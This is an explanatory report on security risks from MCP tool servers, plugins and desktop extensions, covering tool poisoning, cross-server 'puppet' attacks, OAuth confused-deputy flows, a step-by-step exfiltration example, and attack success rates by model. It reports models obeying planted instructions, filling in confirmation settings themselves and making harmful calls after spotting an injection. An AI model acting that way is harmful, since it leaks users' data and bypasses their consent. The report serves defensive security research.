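# Plugin and third-party tool-server risk in AI agents: marketplaces, local servers, desktop extensions and administrator controls

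## What does an agent load when it adds a plugin, a tool server or a desktop extension?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model only produces text. Ordinary software, such as a coding assistant or a desktop chat application, reads that text, runs the tool specified in it and returns the result to the model. Some tools are built in, but most current agents also accept outside tools, which anyone can write, including a software company that wants agents to reach its product, a hobbyist, a colleague in another department or an attacker.

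A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. A desktop extension is a tool server packaged as a single file that a user can install with a click. A plugin is a larger package that can contain tool servers, written instructions for the model and commands that run automatically. All three bring in code, which a computer runs, and text, which the model reads. A defender needs to distinguish the two because a virus scanner might catch bad code but can do little about misleading text.

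### One request from start to finish

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the agent program the "host". For each server it uses, the host creates a "client", a small component that maintains the connection. The overview uses a weather server as an example. Suppose a user has added one and asks the agent whether to pack a coat for San Francisco.

When the agent program starts, it reads its configuration to find which servers to use. It launches the ones that run on the device and contacts the others over the network. It may then send a discovery request to learn which protocol versions and features a server supports. Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol required a handshake for this. The July 2026 release removed the handshake, and each request now carries its own version and identity details. Both approaches remain in use, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude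 Code, uses the newer revision with servers that support it and the older one with the rest.

Next the program requests the server's list of tools. Each entry in the list contains a tool's name, a description and a schema, which formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. The weather tool in the example is named "weather_current" and has a one-line description and two inputs, a location and a choice of units. The agent program merges these entries with those from every other connected server and makes the combined list available to the model.

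Before any tool runs, the model's context (the text it works from) already contains the tool descriptions written by the server's author, alongside the user's request. The model relies on these descriptions to decide which tool fits a task. Attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions in a description, which security researchers call tool poisoning.

Some programs load only part of this text at first. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code starts a session with only the tool names and each server's general instructions, and the model searches for the full definitions when it needs them. This is meant to save space, but it also reduces how much third-party text reaches the model. The model still receives every server's instructions from the start.

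The model then produces output that names the weather tool and fills in the inputs. The agent program turns this into a call and sends it to the server. The server runs its code and returns a result, in this case 68°F and partly cloudy. The program adds the result to the context, and the model either writes its answer or picks another tool. Results are therefore a second way for outside text to enter the context, and a less predictable one, since a server that fetches web pages or emails passes along whatever their authors wrote.

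The model never contacts the server directly. Every message passes through the agent program, which the Model Context Protocol makes responsible for controlling connections and enforcing security policy and consent. How strictly the program does this is largely up to its maker. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that programs show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, but both are worded as "should" rather than "must". It does require clients to treat annotations, the optional labels with which a server marks a tool as, for example, read-only, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, though this rule does not define which servers to trust.

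The list of tools can also change while the server is connected. A server can notify the agent program of a change, and in an interactive terminal session Anthropic's Claude Code then fetches the new list without reconnecting. The tool descriptions in use may therefore differ from the ones the user read at installation.

### Local and remote servers

A local server runs as a process on the user's own device. The agent program starts it by running a command listed in the configuration file. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the two then exchange messages over standard input and output, the basic text channels that operating systems give every program. The command often begins with a package runner such as npx, so one line of configuration can download and run a stranger's code. The runner starts a named package, first downloading it from a public software library if the device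 lacks it.

The server process has the rights of the user who started it. Anthropic's *Desktop extensions* presents this as a limit, because the server can access only what the user can. For most people, that still includes all their documents, and often passwords or access keys in files under their account. MCP governs the messages between the agent program and the server, but it does not confine the process, which can also open files and network connections that no tool call mentions. Asking the user to approve each call will not reveal them. Anthropic adds that these servers transmit no data "unless explicitly designed" to, so whether a server sends data depends on whoever designed it.

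An agent connects to a remote server through a web address instead of starting it with a command. Connecting usually involves a sign-in through OAuth, a common standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The server's code runs on the operator's machines, so it cannot read the user's disk by itself, but it receives whatever the model puts into its calls and can act on the account within the permissions the user granted. The server's descriptions and results enter the model's context, as a local server's do. The operator can replace the code at any time without any visible change on the user's device.

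Anthropic recommends local servers for access to local files, offline work and sensitive company data, and remote servers for internet services and public interfaces. For listing in its directory, it prefers remote servers and treats packaged local ones as a secondary path. Part of the tradeoff is that a local server can keep data on the device but puts third-party code there, while a remote server keeps that code off the device but sends data out.

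### Inside a plugin

Plugin formats vary between agent programs. Claude Code's format has unusually thorough documentation and shows the range of what a plugin can contain. Anthropic defines a Claude Code plugin as a directory of components that the program installs and loads as one unit. The directory usually includes a manifest, a small file that gives the plugin's name, version and description.

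| Component | What it consists of | Text or code | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | A folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts | Text, plus any scripts | Name and description on every turn; full instructions on use |
| Command | A text file that the user or the model can run by name | Text | Name and description on every turn, if the model can run it; full instructions on use |
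| Sub-agent | A description of a specialised helper and its instructions | Text | Description on every turn; full instructions on use |
| Hook | An action tied to an event, such as the end of a file edit | Mostly code | At the event, with no decision by the model |
| Tool server | A command that starts a local server, or a remote address | Code, which supplies text to the model | While the plugin is enabled |
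| Monitor | A shell command that runs in the background | Code, whose output goes to the model as text | Throughout an interactive session |

A plugin can also include language servers, which give the agent information about code, and a hooks module, which is a set of hooks written as JavaScript functions.

Hooks differ most from what people expect of an AI tool. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* lists more than thirty events that can trigger a plugin's hook, including the start of a session, the submission of a prompt and the moment before a tool call. A hook can run a shell command, send the event's details to a web address, call a tool or ask a model a question. A typical hook fixes formatting after each edit. The agent program runs command hooks regardless of the model's judgment, so training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't protect against a harmful command hook.

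Text components can also trigger actions. A skill that contains only prose, for example, can direct the agent to run a command with tools it already has. Anthropic does not let a sub-agent that comes in a plugin define its own hooks, tool servers or permission mode, but the plugin itself can still supply hooks and servers.

An enabled plugin is part of every session, even when the user doesn't need it, and its tool servers start automatically. Someone who installs a plugin for one skill may therefore start several servers they didn't choose. Anthropic describes what a plugin can reach on the device by saying that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you."

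### Inside a desktop extension

A desktop extension is a ZIP archive with the file extension .mcpb (formerly .dxt). It contains a local tool server, the libraries the server depends on, and a manifest. The server can be written in Node.js or Python, or supplied in compiled form, according to the Model Context Protocol project's November 2025 announcement. The manifest lists the server's tools and the settings the user must supply, such as an access key or a choice of folders.

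Anthropic's desktop application, Claude Desktop, includes its own copy of Node.js, so the user needs no developer software. It displays a form for the settings, stores keys in the operating system's secure storage, and passes them to the server at launch. According to Anthropic's *Getting Started with Local MCP Servers on Claude Desktop*, extensions from the company's directory update automatically by default, but people who received a file privately have to install each new version by hand.

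The format is no longer specific to one vendor's application. Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server now available as an MCP Bundle (.mcpb)* (2026) offers the company's cloud-management server as a bundle for Claude Desktop and other compatible programs. Microsoft and the Model Context Protocol project both compare the bundles to browser extensions, and people do install them in a similar way. But a desktop extension has the user's rights, like any other local server, while a browser runs its extensions inside its own permission system.

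### How they reach a device

The oldest way to add a tool server is to edit the agent program's configuration file by hand. The user copies a few lines from the server's instructions, naming a command or an address, and pastes them into the file. Any checking of the server is left to the user.

Developers using Claude Code can share tool servers with their team by putting a file named .mcp.json in the project's repository. Everyone who opens the project then gets the same servers. Anyone who can change the repository can change that file, so Claude Code asks for approval before using the servers in it. A freshly downloaded repository cannot approve its own servers, because Claude Code ignores such approvals until the user trusts the folder. But in non-interactive runs, such as automated jobs, Claude Code cannot show the approval prompt, and it loads the project's servers without asking.

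Public catalogues and registries help people find servers, but a listing is not evidence that anybody has examined the code. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,630 entries from six catalogues over 14 days. Only 8,401 were valid projects (8,060 servers and 341 clients) after placeholders, inactive copies and projects without working code were filtered out. Some catalogues only index servers, while others also host them, so that a user connects to the catalogue's cloud and runs nothing locally.

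Vendors' directories are more selective. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory, which are tool servers that users link to Claude. The equivalent for plugins is a marketplace, which in Claude Code is a catalogue file that lists plugins and where to fetch them, rather than a hosted store. Claude Code adds Anthropic's official marketplace automatically the first time a user opens an interactive terminal session, unless a managed policy blocks it. Users have to add the community marketplace themselves. Every other marketplace counts as third-party, even one that belongs to the user's employer.

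An organisation can build its own marketplace in the same format by putting the catalogue file in a code repository or on an internal web server. Staff can then browse the plugins from within the application. Anthropic said in 2025 that owners of business accounts can also upload their own desktop extensions for colleagues to install with a click.

Finally, administrators can deploy tools without any action by the user. In the edition of Claude Desktop for organisations that get their models through a third party, administrators can push tool servers to every device. These servers appear in the user's list, but the user cannot remove them. Administrators do this through device management, in which a central console sends settings and software to each of the organisation's computers. The agent program reads the settings from configuration profiles on macOS or registry policies on Windows,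 which ordinary users cannot edit. Administrators can also forbid tools this way.

One computer can have servers from several of these routes at once, and the same server may appear more than once. Anthropic's Claude Code connects to a duplicated server only once, following a fixed order of precedence. Servers the organisation supplies through managed settings come first, then those the user added for the current project, those from the project file, and those from plugins. An inventory of a device has to cover every route, since the settings file alone will miss servers that came with a plugin.

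### From 2024 to 2026

The Model Context Protocol specification initially defined two ways to connect, one for local servers and one for servers reached over the web. Anthropic later wrote that local servers were hard to set up because users needed developer software, had to edit configuration files, ran into conflicts between software versions, and had to search GitHub to find servers. As a result, most people who installed one were developers with some idea of what they were running.

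Anthropic introduced desktop extensions in mid-2025 to remove those obstacles, and said it wanted to reach people who were not developers. In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol project took over the format so that other applications could adopt it. Claude Code gained plugins and plugin marketplaces that same autumn. An earlier version of Anthropic's plugin reference listed only commands, sub-agents, hooks and tool servers as components, so skills, monitors and the rest were added later.

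Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, reports that the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now looks after the protocol. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 2,500 contributors since the protocol's launch. According to Faisal, developers were downloading the MCP libraries for building clients and servers more than 700 million times a month by November 2026, up from about 90 million a year earlier. More than 10,000 connectors were available for Claude.

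The download figures overstate the number of people involved, because automated systems can download the same kit again each time they build a program. Tool calls are a better measure of use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many calls over MCP in August 2026 as in January, although the increase may look so large partly because the starting level was low.

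## How can a plugin or tool server cause harm?

A plugin or tool server can cause harm in four main ways. Its code can misuse the permissions of the user who runs it. The text it supplies can steer the model. A bug in a legitimate server can let hostile content take control of it. And a server that holds passwords or access keys can use them on behalf of someone who isn't authorized to use them. The attacker and the user's chances of noticing differ in each case, and one incident can combine several of these.

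### Code that runs with the user's rights

A malicious local server can do anything other malware could do from the user's account, such as copying access keys, installing a back door or using the processor to mine cryptocurrency. The attacker is usually the server's author, but could also be someone who has taken over the author's account or a library the server depends on.

The harm can start before the agent calls any tool. If a package contains an install script, the package manager can run it during installation. The server's start-up code runs as soon as the agent program launches the server. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When MCP Servers Attack* that malicious start-up code takes effect before the user or the model has interacted with the server. Most agent programs also relaunch every configured server each time they start, so the code runs again after every restart.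 A malicious command hook in a plugin can also run before any tool call.

Launch settings can increase the risk. Zhao and colleagues describe a server that runs in Docker, a tool that normally separates a program from the rest of the computer. The settings in the server's instructions give the server access to the entire disk, which defeats the purpose of using Docker. A user who copies the settings may not realise they grant this access.

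A malicious server can look to the user like a working tool. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for MCP, includes a server that reports success while it opens a remote-control connection for the attacker. The conversation looks normal, and the connection is visible only in the technical record of the run.

An approval prompt gives little protection here. Start-up code runs before any prompt for a tool call appears, and that prompt shows the tool's name and inputs, not what the code will do with them. A prompt at installation is early enough, but some programs don't show the command they are about to run. Model Context Protocol's *1024 mcp client security requirements for local server*, a proposal to change the standard, describes one-click installations that run commands without letting the user review them. Even the full command may reveal only the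 name of a package.

### Text that steers the model

An attacker can also put instructions in text the model reads and rely on the model to carry them out with its tools. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) identifies three places where a server can supply such text: a tool's description, the descriptions of its inputs, and the results it returns.

*Jumping the line* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains why poisoned tool descriptions undermine approval. A tool's description can change the model's behaviour even if the agent never calls the tool, but MCP's consent rules rest on the assumption that a tool can do harm only when called.

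Some poisoned descriptions affect calls to the tool they describe. *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a search tool whose description instructs the model to read a secret access key and include it with the search. The key then reaches the attacker as an ordinary input. Zhao and colleagues present a less obvious version, a restaurant-booking tool that requests health information on the pretext of checking for allergies.

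A malicious server can also change how the model uses another server whose tools appear in the same list. Song and colleagues call this a "puppet attack". In their example, a user has a trusted cryptocurrency wallet server and a malicious second server. The second server's description states that all transfers must go to a certain address, supposedly a privacy service. When the user asks to send money, the model calls the trusted wallet with the attacker's address. The wallet server works as its author intended, so inspecting its code would reveal nothing wrong.

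Zhao and colleagues built a broader version, a tool described as a security check. According to its description, the model must call it after every other tool and pass it that tool's output. A model that complies sends the attacker data from every server it uses. An attacker can also give a server a misleading name. A server called "official-paypal-server" may look more trustworthy to the model than PayPal's real one.

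Instructions in tool results work in much the same way, but more people can plant them. The attacker may be the server's author. Zhao and colleagues describe a memo tool that saves the user's note and then returns an instruction to email it to an outside address. The attacker can also be someone with no connection to the server, such as the owner of a website it fetches or the sender of an email it reads. In that case the server's code and descriptions are harmless.

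Users may have trouble spotting an attack because, as Song and colleagues note, agent programs often show them a simplified tool description while the model receives the whole text. An approval prompt can reveal an attack that ends in a tool call, such as a payment to the wrong address, but only if the user reads the inputs and knows what they should be. The prompt doesn't help when the attack changes only the model's answer. Song and colleagues tested such an attack with a tool that looked up the price of the cryptocurrency Ether. The tool's description led the model to report a price 10% too low, and the only tool call was the one the user expected.

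### Flaws in honest servers

*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that tool servers are ordinary code with ordinary flaws, which attackers can now reach by a new path. One example is command injection. If a tool inserts a file name into an operating system command without checking the name first, certain characters in it can make the system run a second command of the attacker's choosing.

With a conventional program, an attacker needs some way to send the harmful input. With an agent, the attacker may only need to leave text where the agent will read it, such as in a bug report or on a web page. The model then passes the harmful input to the tool.

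*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) lists several publicly disclosed flaws in MCP software. Injected text could lead a model to send harmful inputs to ios-simulator-mcp, a server that lets agents operate a simulated iPhone, and the server passed them unchecked to the system's command line. A data-science server ran scripts in a restricted environment that they could escape.

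Another flaw was in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to remote servers. A malicious remote server could run commands on the user's device by sending the program a crafted sign-in address. Normally, only a local server has that kind of access to the device.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in an existing server doesn't need to publish a tool or persuade anyone to install one. The user sees a legitimate and perhaps well-known tool doing a routine job. An approval prompt might display the harmful input, but only someone who understands command syntax is likely to recognise it. The mcp-remote attack happened during sign-in, before there was any tool call for the user to approve.

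### Servers that misuse their authority

In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. A tool server can easily become one because many of them hold keys to mailboxes, databases or cloud accounts. An attacker who can get the server to use its key doesn't need to steal it.

Rashidi describes a recent case involving the tool server for Kong Konnect, a platform for managing the interfaces between programs. Injected text could cause the server to make requests that the user never intended. Because these requests carried the user's authority, the system receiving them would probably have accepted them.

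Attackers can also exploit sign-in systems. When a user signs in through OAuth, the service issues an access token, a string of characters that a program presents as proof of permission. A token should work only with the server it was made for. Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* warns against "token passthrough", in which a tool server accepts a token without checking whom it was for and forwards it to another service. An attacker with a token for one service may then be able to use it to access another. The protocol, first published by Anthropic, forbids this in its current version and requires servers to check that each token was meant for them.

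The confused-deputy attack in the Model Context Protocol guidance involves proxy servers, which stand between agents and another company's service. Such a proxy may sign in to the service under one identity for all of its users. The attack then works as follows:

1. A user approves the proxy's access to the service, and the service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the decision.
2. An attacker registers a program with the proxy and sends the user a link that starts a new sign-in for that program.
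3. The user clicks the link. The service finds the cookie, assumes that the user has already agreed and skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy passes the resulting authorisation code to an address that the attacker chose, and the attacker uses the code to gain access.

The proxy can prevent this by showing its own consent screen for each program. Under the guidance, it must also wait until the user has agreed before storing its own consent cookie, because otherwise an attacker could bypass that screen too.

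In this attack, the user sees a link and perhaps a brief redirect. The agent calls no tool, so an approval prompt for tool calls won't reveal the attack. When there is a call to approve, the prompt shows the agent's request to the server but not which credentials the server will use or how much access they give. Birhan and colleagues tested servers that returned more data than the task needed, and these attacks succeeded in 92.6% of trials.

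In some cases the model can limit the damage. When error messages or logs contained access tokens, the attacks succeeded in 6.7% of trials with Claude Opus 4.7 and in all trials with Grok 4.3.

### How three acceptable tools can leak data together

Suppose an agent has a file server that can read the user's documents and a mail server that can read and send messages. The user then adds a weather server that fetches public forecasts. The weather server may seem the safest of the three because it can't open the user's files and receives only the name of a place.

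The user asks the agent to check whether Saturday will be dry enough for a garden party and to email the answer to a friend. An attacker has planted an instruction on a web page that the weather server uses.

1. The agent program gives the model the user's request and the tool descriptions from all three servers.
2. The model calls the weather tool with the name of the town. The weather server fetches the page and returns its text, including the attacker's instruction to find the user's tax return and send it to an outside address.
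3. The agent program adds this text to the model's context. The user's request and the attacker's instruction are now in the same context, and the model may fail to tell which one has authority.
4. If the model follows the attacker's instruction, it calls the file server. The agent program adds the contents of the tax return to the context.
5. The model calls the mail server with the attacker's address as the recipient and the tax return as the message. The mail server sends it.
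6. The model emails the forecast to the friend and tells the user that the task is done.

All three servers worked correctly. The weather server never had access to the tax return, and no server contacted another. The data moved through the model's context, which the agent program assembled from every server's output.

The leak requires an agent that can read private data, take in text that an outsider can influence, and send data out. If it lacks any one of these abilities, this attack fails. If the mail server could only save drafts, for example, the tax return would stay in the user's account. A reviewer who examines the weather server alone can't detect the problem, because the leak also depends on which other servers the user has.

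If the attacker wrote the weather server, they can put the instruction in the tool description instead. It may then reach the model in every session, even when nobody asks about the weather.

The weather server isn't necessary either. Incoming email is also text from outsiders, so the file and mail servers could produce the same leak without it. The mail server alone has all three abilities, since it holds private messages, receives text from strangers and can send email.

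Many servers bring in outside text. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) examines 20 servers drawn at random from 86 popular ones, and all 20 use at least one external data source. These sources range from public web pages, which anyone with a website can influence, to workplace services and cloud platforms that require a login.

In the garden party example, an approval prompt before the file server's call would probably look routine. A prompt before the email could stop the leak if the agent program displayed one that showed the recipient and the message, and the user read it.

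### Whether anyone checks the call

Many agent programs run tool calls without asking for approval by default. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the default behavior of 41 popular open-source agent programs and development kits. Thirty-two had no approval step for an ordinary tool call, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. Only seven prompted before ordinary calls.

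Commercial products appear more likely to require a person's approval before running a dangerous tool. The researchers paired each application with a sample of tools that can do lasting damage, such as deleting data or sending money. In 60.7% of these pairs, the tool could run without a person's approval. The figure fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, which they assessed from documentation rather than code.

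Servers rarely make up for a missing confirmation prompt. An estimated 90% of destructive tools in the researchers' registry sample had no confirmation step of their own. Some servers require a confirmation setting before they delete anything, but the model can often fill it in without asking the user.

Yao and colleagues tested the consequences with a harmless note-keeping server. The user asked the agent to list some notes and delete one of them. The returned list contained a planted instruction to delete another note. Across 960 runs with four low-cost models, the agent deleted the second note 479 times. A fifth model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did so in 240 runs. On servers with a confirmation setting, the models often supplied the confirmation themselves, even when the planted text didn't mention it.

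People also stop reading permission prompts, which Trail of Bits calls "human-as-the-rubber-stamp". Song and colleagues interviewed 20 participants, mostly researchers, students, developers and security staff. Nine admitted that they no longer looked closely at warnings and permission requests after the first few uses, and five said they habitually turned on automatic approval.

The same participants had trouble recognising dangerous servers. They chose servers for a travel-planning agent from a mock catalogue of 13, four of which were malicious, and 15 of the 20 participants picked at least one malicious server. The researchers then told them that four were malicious and asked them to identify which. Only one person found all four, and eight found none. The sample was small, but most participants had some technical experience, so ordinary office workers would be unlikely to do better.

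### Success rates in the laboratory

The first systematic tests, in 2025, found that malicious servers usually succeeded. Song and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on five models, making 30 attempts per attack on each model. Attacks through a tool's description succeeded in 64% of attempts. Attacks that used one server's text to misuse another server's tools succeeded in 52%, and attacks through hostile text from an outside source succeeded in 81%.

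Results varied widely between models. GPT-4o refused every attempt to misuse another server's tools but fell for hostile outside text 83% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest overall attack success rate, 29%, mainly because it was bad at using tools, not because it recognised the attacks.

Zhao and colleagues built twelve malicious servers, each attacking through a different part of the server. They tested most of them in Claude Desktop, in the code editor Cursor and in an agent program of their own, with five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tried each attack 15 times per combination of program and model.

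Six of the servers succeeded every time in every combination tested. Four of them relied on malicious code and one on unsafe launch settings. The success of these five is unsurprising because the programs didn't check whether a server's code matched its stated purpose, and the model had no chance to refuse. The sixth returned harmful content in its results, which all the models passed on to the user.

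Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in 89% of attempts on average, but the rate depended on the agent program. With GPT-4o, the attack always worked in the researchers' own program but never in Cursor. When the researchers copied Cursor's standing instructions to the model into their own program, the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%.

Another early benchmark, MCPTox, covered 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real servers. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that MCPTox mainly found a general failure across 20 agent setups, with more capable models often easier to exploit. Song and colleagues saw a similar pattern. A plausible reason is that carrying out the attack requires a model to follow instructions and use tools well.

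Newer results no longer fit that pattern. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios in 12 configurations. Eleven configurations used frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, and one used OpenAI's programming interface directly. Each test had an honest server that could read files and send web requests, a malicious server with poisoned text, and a planted secret. Only the honest server's tools could send the secret over the network, as in the garden party example.

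The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of completed tests overall. The rates for individual models matter more, because the overall figure depends on which models the researchers tested.

| Model | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
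| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor, so neither a model's age nor its size reliably predicts how well it will resist. In four of the ten tests that Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

This study counts outcomes of different severity as successful attacks. In 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, the secret reached the researchers' server. In another 487, the server received a request without the secret. In most of the rest, the model made a harmful call to a dummy tool that recorded the call but sent nothing.

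The low rates may also understate the risk. The scenarios drew on published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data, and each scenario was a single exchange. An attacker who adapts to a particular model could succeed more often.

The choice of framework mattered much less than the choice of model. Nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and none deliberately checked tool descriptions for hostile instructions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects a tool whose name duplicates an existing one.

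Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of LangChain, a widely used framework, replied that their library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework treats tool servers as trusted. In practice, this leaves whoever installs the servers to decide which ones to trust.

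Birhan and colleagues found much higher attack success rates in tests published in October 2026. Across nine models and 25 types of attack, attacks succeeded 64.4% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 failed 67.5% of these tests, compared with 12.4% of Shaikh and Montaruli's. The main reason is probably the choice of attacks, since Birhan and colleagues also included flawed client software, impostor servers and interference with the network connection.

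Some of those attacks never pass through the model's context. In one, the attacker redirects the agent's connection to a different server, and in another, exploits a flaw in the client software. Both succeeded in every trial with all nine models. In a test of eight attacks, filters that scan the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results for hostile text cut the average success rate from 80.6% to 41.2%, but the redirected connection still worked every time. A better model or a text filter can reduce the danger from hostile instructions, but neither can stop an attack that happens outside the text it reads.

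## How common are malicious and unsafe servers and plugins?

A server or plugin can be unsafe because someone built it to cause harm, or because an honest developer carelessly left a flaw that others can exploit. Researchers count the two separately. Scanners can search the source code of thousands of projects for flaws, but a person usually has to examine each suspicious item to judge whether it was meant to cause harm.

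Carelessness is much more common than malice. About 7.6% of servers in the official MCP registry have a serious weakness, according to a September 2026 census. Malicious items make up well under 1% of most large collections of skills, the instruction folders that agents read. The exception is one marketplace in early 2026, where security companies judged as much as a fifth of the skills to be malicious.

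### A census of the official registry

Anyone can list a server in the official MCP registry, a public index that points to code and web addresses on other sites. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026 and followed their links to the code-hosting site GitHub, obtaining source code for 14,353. Most of the others had no usable link or linked to a project that no longer existed. Kraishan left these servers out of the percentages instead of assuming they were safe.

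A scanner then searched the code for 31 text patterns, each a sign of one of eight weaknesses. It checked up to 40 files per project and never ran the servers. Such a scanner raises many false alarms. For example, it can detect that a program passes text to the operating system's command line, but often can't determine whether an outsider could influence that text.

Kraishan labelled 414 items by hand to find out how often the scanner was wrong. They comprised 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing and 294 findings, 42 for each of the seven weaknesses it had detected at least once. Only 165 of the 294 findings were real, and accuracy varied widely between weaknesses.

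Kraishan used these results to correct each figure. For example, the scanner flagged 152 of the 14,353 servers (1.06%) for command injection, but in the hand-labelled sample only 7 of 42 such flags, or one in six, were right. Applying that rate to all 152 gives about 25 servers, or 0.18% of those scanned. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 0.09% and 0.32%.

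| Weakness | What it means | Servers flagged | Correct flags in sample | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | The server accepts connections without checking who is asking | 9.57% | 30 of 42 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | The server uses a library without fixing its version | 2.96% | 39 of 42 | 2.75% |
| Unvalidated fetch | The server fetches addresses it receives without checking them | 1.33% | 30 of 42 | 0.95% |
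| Command injection | Input can reach the operating system as a command | 1.06% | 7 of 42 | 0.18% |
| Ambient authority | The server has broader access than it needs | 0.88% | 10 of 42 | 0.21% |
| Insecure secrets | The server handles passwords or access keys unsafely | 0.69% | 16 of 42 | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | The server forwards a caller's access token to another service | 0.68% | 33 of 42 | 0.54% |
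| Tool poisoning | A tool description contains hidden instructions for the model | 0% | No flags to check | – |

The scanner flagged 15.21% of servers for at least one weakness and 11.14% for at least one high-severity weakness. Kraishan rates unauthenticated exposure, command injection, token passthrough and tool poisoning as high severity. After correction, the high-severity figure falls to about 7.6%, roughly the sum of the corrected shares for these weaknesses. Adding the shares is reasonable because few servers have more than one of them.

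Unauthenticated exposure accounts for most of that 7.6%, and it usually results from one or two lines of configuration. Some servers accept connections from the whole network when they only need them from the user's own computer. Others have their sign-in check switched off, or accept requests from any website open in a browser. Kraishan traces these settings to the templates and frameworks developers start from, and argues that safer defaults there would be the easiest way to reduce the risk.

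The rate of uncorrected flags varied between groups of servers. Of the 308 servers that still use an outdated method of remote connection, 44.2% had a high-severity flag. The rate for servers in the desktop extension format was about 16% to 17%, similar to the rate for Python packages. That is about twice the 8.0% for packages from npm, the main public library of JavaScript software. Therefore, the fact that a server is packaged for one-click installation is no sign that its code is better.

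The corrected figures may still be too low. Two of the 120 unflagged files contained a real weakness, token passthrough in both cases. That miss rate of 1.7% applies to each file, and the average project supplied about 19 files, so the share of projects with a missed weakness could be higher. One person assigned all the labels, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

### No sign of overt tool poisoning

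The scanner found no tool poisoning, the most widely discussed attack specific to MCP, among 14,353 servers. If the scanner could recognise every case, this would mean a true rate below about 0.03%.

Kraishan acknowledges that the scan could not rule out malicious tool descriptions. Its patterns match obvious wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or to hide an action from the user, and an attacker can disguise the text. The scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 projects, so it had none to check for most of them. A remote server can also send the agent a different description from the one in its public code.

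The result shows that poisoning of the kind seen in published demonstrations is rare in the registry's open code. Problems with network settings are more common, and an organisation that scans only for poisoned descriptions would miss them.

### Popularity as a safety signal

Users who can't read code often judge servers by popularity, and many catalogues encourage this by showing each project's GitHub stars. Stars are little help in judging most of the registry, because the median server has one star and 7,156 have none.

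Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of weaknesses. When the servers were divided into ten groups by popularity, the most popular group had the lowest rate of high-severity flags (7.5%) and the second-least popular group had the highest (18.6%), but the rates in between followed no steady trend. The second-least popular group may have the highest rate because its servers are just visible enough for people to use but get little scrutiny.

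Stars look more useful among servers with the same age and amount of code. In that comparison, the odds of a high-severity flag are about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers have more flags, partly because the scanner has more code in which to find a match. The analysis doesn't correct for false alarms, which may make some large, popular projects look worse than they are.

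Recent updates and the presence of a licence did not reliably predict a server's safety once the model accounted for size and age. The full model, which also included stars, explained only a small part of the difference between servers, so a user can't judge a server's safety from its project page.

### Why other surveys give different figures

Published rates of unsafe servers range from about 1% to more than 90%. Much of the spread comes from which servers the researchers examined, what they counted as unsafe and what total they divided by.

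*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.2% of servers contain a general security vulnerability. The paper's summary gives its sample as 1,899 servers, but the 7.2% is 42 of the 583 projects with at least ten stars, a threshold that most of the registry in the 2026 census wouldn't have met. The researchers used SonarQube, a general-purpose code checker, which most often found passwords or access keys left in the code. It found no vulnerabilities in the 61 servers that Anthropic listed as official integrations. That is a small sample, but a server's publisher may be a better guide to its security than its stars.

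The same paper reports a tool poisoning rate of 5.5%, which seems to contradict the census. That figure comes from a different scanner, mcp-scan, which the researchers ran on a random sample of 83 servers. The scan succeeded on 73 and flagged four of them for "potential" poisoning. Even if all four flags were right, the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

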